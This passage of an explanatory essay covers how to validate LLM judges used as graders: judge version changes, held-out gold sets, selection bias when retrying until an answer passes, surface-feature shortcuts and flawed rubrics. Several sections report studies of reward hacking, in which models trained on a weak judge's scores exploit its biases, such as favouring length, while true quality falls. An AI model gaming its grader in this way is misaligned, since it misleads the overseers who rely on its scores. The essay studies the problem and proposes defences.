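Gemma's average score hardly changed, because rises and falls partly cancelled out. The new version separated good proposals from bad ones better than the old one, so the change was probably an improvement, but the old pass mark no longer meant the same thing. The new Mistral model was nearly useless for scoring proposals, although it still wrote comments specific to each one and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in clean ones. The problem was therefore in converting its assessment into a score. The same model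 still distinguished good code reviews from bad ones.

If a new version of the judge moves all scores by about the same amount, a new pass mark may be enough. If it changes the order of the items, no pass mark can restore that order, so the team has to rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If it gives almost every item the same score, the team shouldn't use it for that task.

Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls on known items before switching models, to identify the kind of change. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then froze them and tested the method on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the 48 known items, the method correctly detected a move towards strictness, but only 12.5% of the items crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% in a larger set. A small test can evidently identify the kind of change but badly understate its effect.

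The shop's equivalent is to rerun the gold traces after every change to the grader and compare the verdicts one by one. Comparing only the totals could miss a new error that offsets a corrected one. Frozen traces also help explain a sudden change in the pass rate on live traffic. If the grader's verdicts on the frozen traces have changed too, the grader is at least partly responsible. If they haven't, the cause is more likely the agent or its customers. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem by switching to a smaller judge in one test and giving the same judge a stricter prompt in another.

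A grader can also become less accurate without being changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement with people when users, policies or the mix of cases change. Retesting on the old gold traces can't detect this, because they don't contain the new cases, so the shop needs to label a new random sample from time to time.

### Reusing the gold traces

Developers usually respond to a judge's mistakes by revising its prompt. *PromptOps* notes that a revision that fixes known failures can break cases the judge used to handle well. The revised prompt can also look better than it is when tested on gold traces that the developer read while writing it.

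Choosing between prompts has a similar effect, even if nobody reads a trace. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 gold traces, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91% on average. The team will choose that prompt and report 91%, but on new traces it will be right 85% of the time. The inflation is smaller when the prompts mostly make the same mistakes. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits the general result to Smith and Winkler, who named it the optimizer's curse in 2006.

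The standard protection is to divide the gold traces into a development set and a held-out set before any tuning. Developers may read the development set as often as they like, but they keep the held-out set closed until they have settled on a prompt, then use it to measure that prompt's accuracy. Near-copies, such as a trace with a planted fault and its clean parent, have to go into the same set. Otherwise, a prompt tuned on one gets an unfair advantage on the other.

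If the grader does badly on the held-out set and someone revises the prompt after reading the errors, those traces become development traces, and the next measurement needs new held-out traces. Even the total score reveals some information about the held-out set if the team keeps making changes until the total improves, so the team should record how many times it has used the set. Old development traces remain useful for checking that known mistakes haven't returned.

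### Graders as targets

A held-out set doesn't help if optimising changes the cases the model is used on. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a model is accurate on ordinary data and the analyst splits the sample properly. The option the model rates highest is still far worse than predicted, because it lies where the model had little data. A grader is in a similar position when a developer keeps only the runs it passes, or trains an agent on its verdicts.

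Selection alone can cause the problem. Let r be the share of answers to a question that the grader passes, and m the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the grader passes every right answer, the share of its passes that are wrong is

m(1 − r) / (r(1 − m)).

If m, the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, is 10%, then 11% of the passes are wrong on a question where half the answers pass. That share rises to 33% when a quarter pass and 78% when an eighth pass, because harder questions get fewer right answers while the grader accepts wrong ones at the same rate. A system that retries until an answer passes will therefore return mostly wrong answers to the hardest questions.

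Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this trend in mathematics problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker passed one of its answers, then had people recheck a sample of the passed answers. The share of wrong answers was 28% when two attempts were enough, 35% when the model needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two LLM judges marked only 24.4% and 12.6% of the last group wrong, so using either judge instead of people would have missed at least half of the errors.

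Faulty programs that pass the tests limit what retrying can achieve. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker coding models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts at passing the tests. When they penalized each faulty program that passed, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing was free.

Training on a grader's scores can do more damage than using them for selection, because training changes the outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Averaging several gradings reduces the noise but leaves the bias. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher scores to long answers. This does little harm while answers are of similar length, but training on the scores rewards longer answers, and the error can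 then become large.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's accuracy changes during training. They first compared judges with a panel of three stronger models on answers from an untrained model. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. The researchers then trained the model on the scores from one judge or the other.

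At regular intervals, the team calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The panel can also make mistakes, and the team trained each configuration only once, but the results suggest that a better judge delays or reduces the problem without removing it.

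*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence. During training on medical questions, the training judge's score on a separate benchmark climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The team tried ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion counted every time. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell by 16.4 to 18.0 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

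A judge's accuracy measured before a model is trained against it is poor evidence of its accuracy afterwards. A developer should keep a second grader out of training and regularly have people label some of the highest-scoring outputs. If the training score keeps rising while the second grader's scores and the human labels get worse, the developer should stop training and read the outputs.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

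A grader may match the gold labels by relying on something that usually accompanies a fault. For example, agents that stop early may write short replies, so a grader that flags short replies would catch many of these agents without checking what they did. It would miss an agent that stops early but writes a long reply.

One JUDGE-BENCH dataset has both ordinary pairs of answers and adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer has misleading surface qualities. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on the ordinary pairs and 0.58 on the adversarial ones. The kappa of Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model, fell from 0.54 to 0.06.

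Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are measuring quality. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that strong judges often respond to the same surface features, such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. When each judge wrote its own rubric, agreement fell to a correlation of about 0.24. Much of the agreement under a common rubric may therefore come from the rubric rather than a shared standard of quality.

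Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations. In about a third of cases, the answer met only one part of a multi-part requirement. In about a fifth, the judge accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim the rubric required. The weak and strong training judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

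Reading a judge's explanation can expose such mistakes, but the explanation may have little to do with the verdict. The new Mistral model, for example, gave detailed comments but nearly constant scores. Testing the judge with planted faults and harmless edits is more informative. A judge that flags a correct reply after the tester shortens it is probably relying on length.

### Following the wrong rule

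A judge can apply its rubric well and still reward worse work. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with their stronger judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

The rubric seems to explain much of the conflict. About 90% of its weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. A more accurate judge would still have rewarded the longer answers, because they contained more of the content listed in the rubric. No people took part in this comparison, so the 78.4% doesn't measure human preference.

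Gold labels derived from the grader's rubric share its flaws, so someone also has to judge a sample of the results without the rubric and compare those judgements with the grader's verdicts. The shop could also check what happened after each run. If it later reverses many of the refunds that the grader passed, the rubric is probably missing a condition.

### Does testing ever end?

A sceptic can object that every remedy in this section is another test, which may itself be wrong. The grader is tested against gold labels, a second labeller checks those labels, and an adjudicator settles disagreements, but the adjudicator presumably needs checking too. This worry is practical as well as philosophical, because Hill's tools repeatedly reported success while measuring nothing. Bavaresco and colleagues concede that people and models may agree because they have similar biases, and that the human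 labellers may need validating as well. The sceptic concludes that if each test is only as reliable as the test used to check it, and none is infallible, none of them establishes anything.

A mistake in one test can show up in another that works differently. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a judge that marked a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run recorded 190 answers as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect, which implied that the model had initially answered every question correctly. That was implausible because small models get some trivia questions wrong, and knowing this was enough to find the fault without a better judge. The code that read the verdicts had apparently found the word "correct" inside "incorrect".

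Two fallible judges can also provide evidence that neither provides alone. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, one judge's scores rose during training while the other's fell. A constant bias in either judge couldn't have caused this, because it would have shifted all of that judge's scores equally. Errors that changed during training could have, so the team also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the answers had changed.

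A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Two checks may not fail independently, but running both on the same planted faults shows how often they miss the same ones, at least for those kinds of fault.

A test can be tested without requiring an endless series of further tests. Zhang and Yang repeatedly resampled their known items to see how reliably their method would have caught the new Mistral model's failure. They looked at two warning signs: poor separation between clean and flawed proposals, and a large share of identical scores. The first appeared in only 51% of the resamples, but the second was far past its threshold, so they use both.

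The checks also get smaller and simpler. A grader may judge a million runs, while the gold set contains a few hundred and there are only a few dozen disputes. The last question may be whether a refund at step 5 came within three steps of a check at step 1, which anyone can answer by counting. People can still miscount, and they can all misread the rule in the same way, so the sceptic is right that errors may remain. But an error is much less likely to escape several checks that would fail for different reasons than to escape one.
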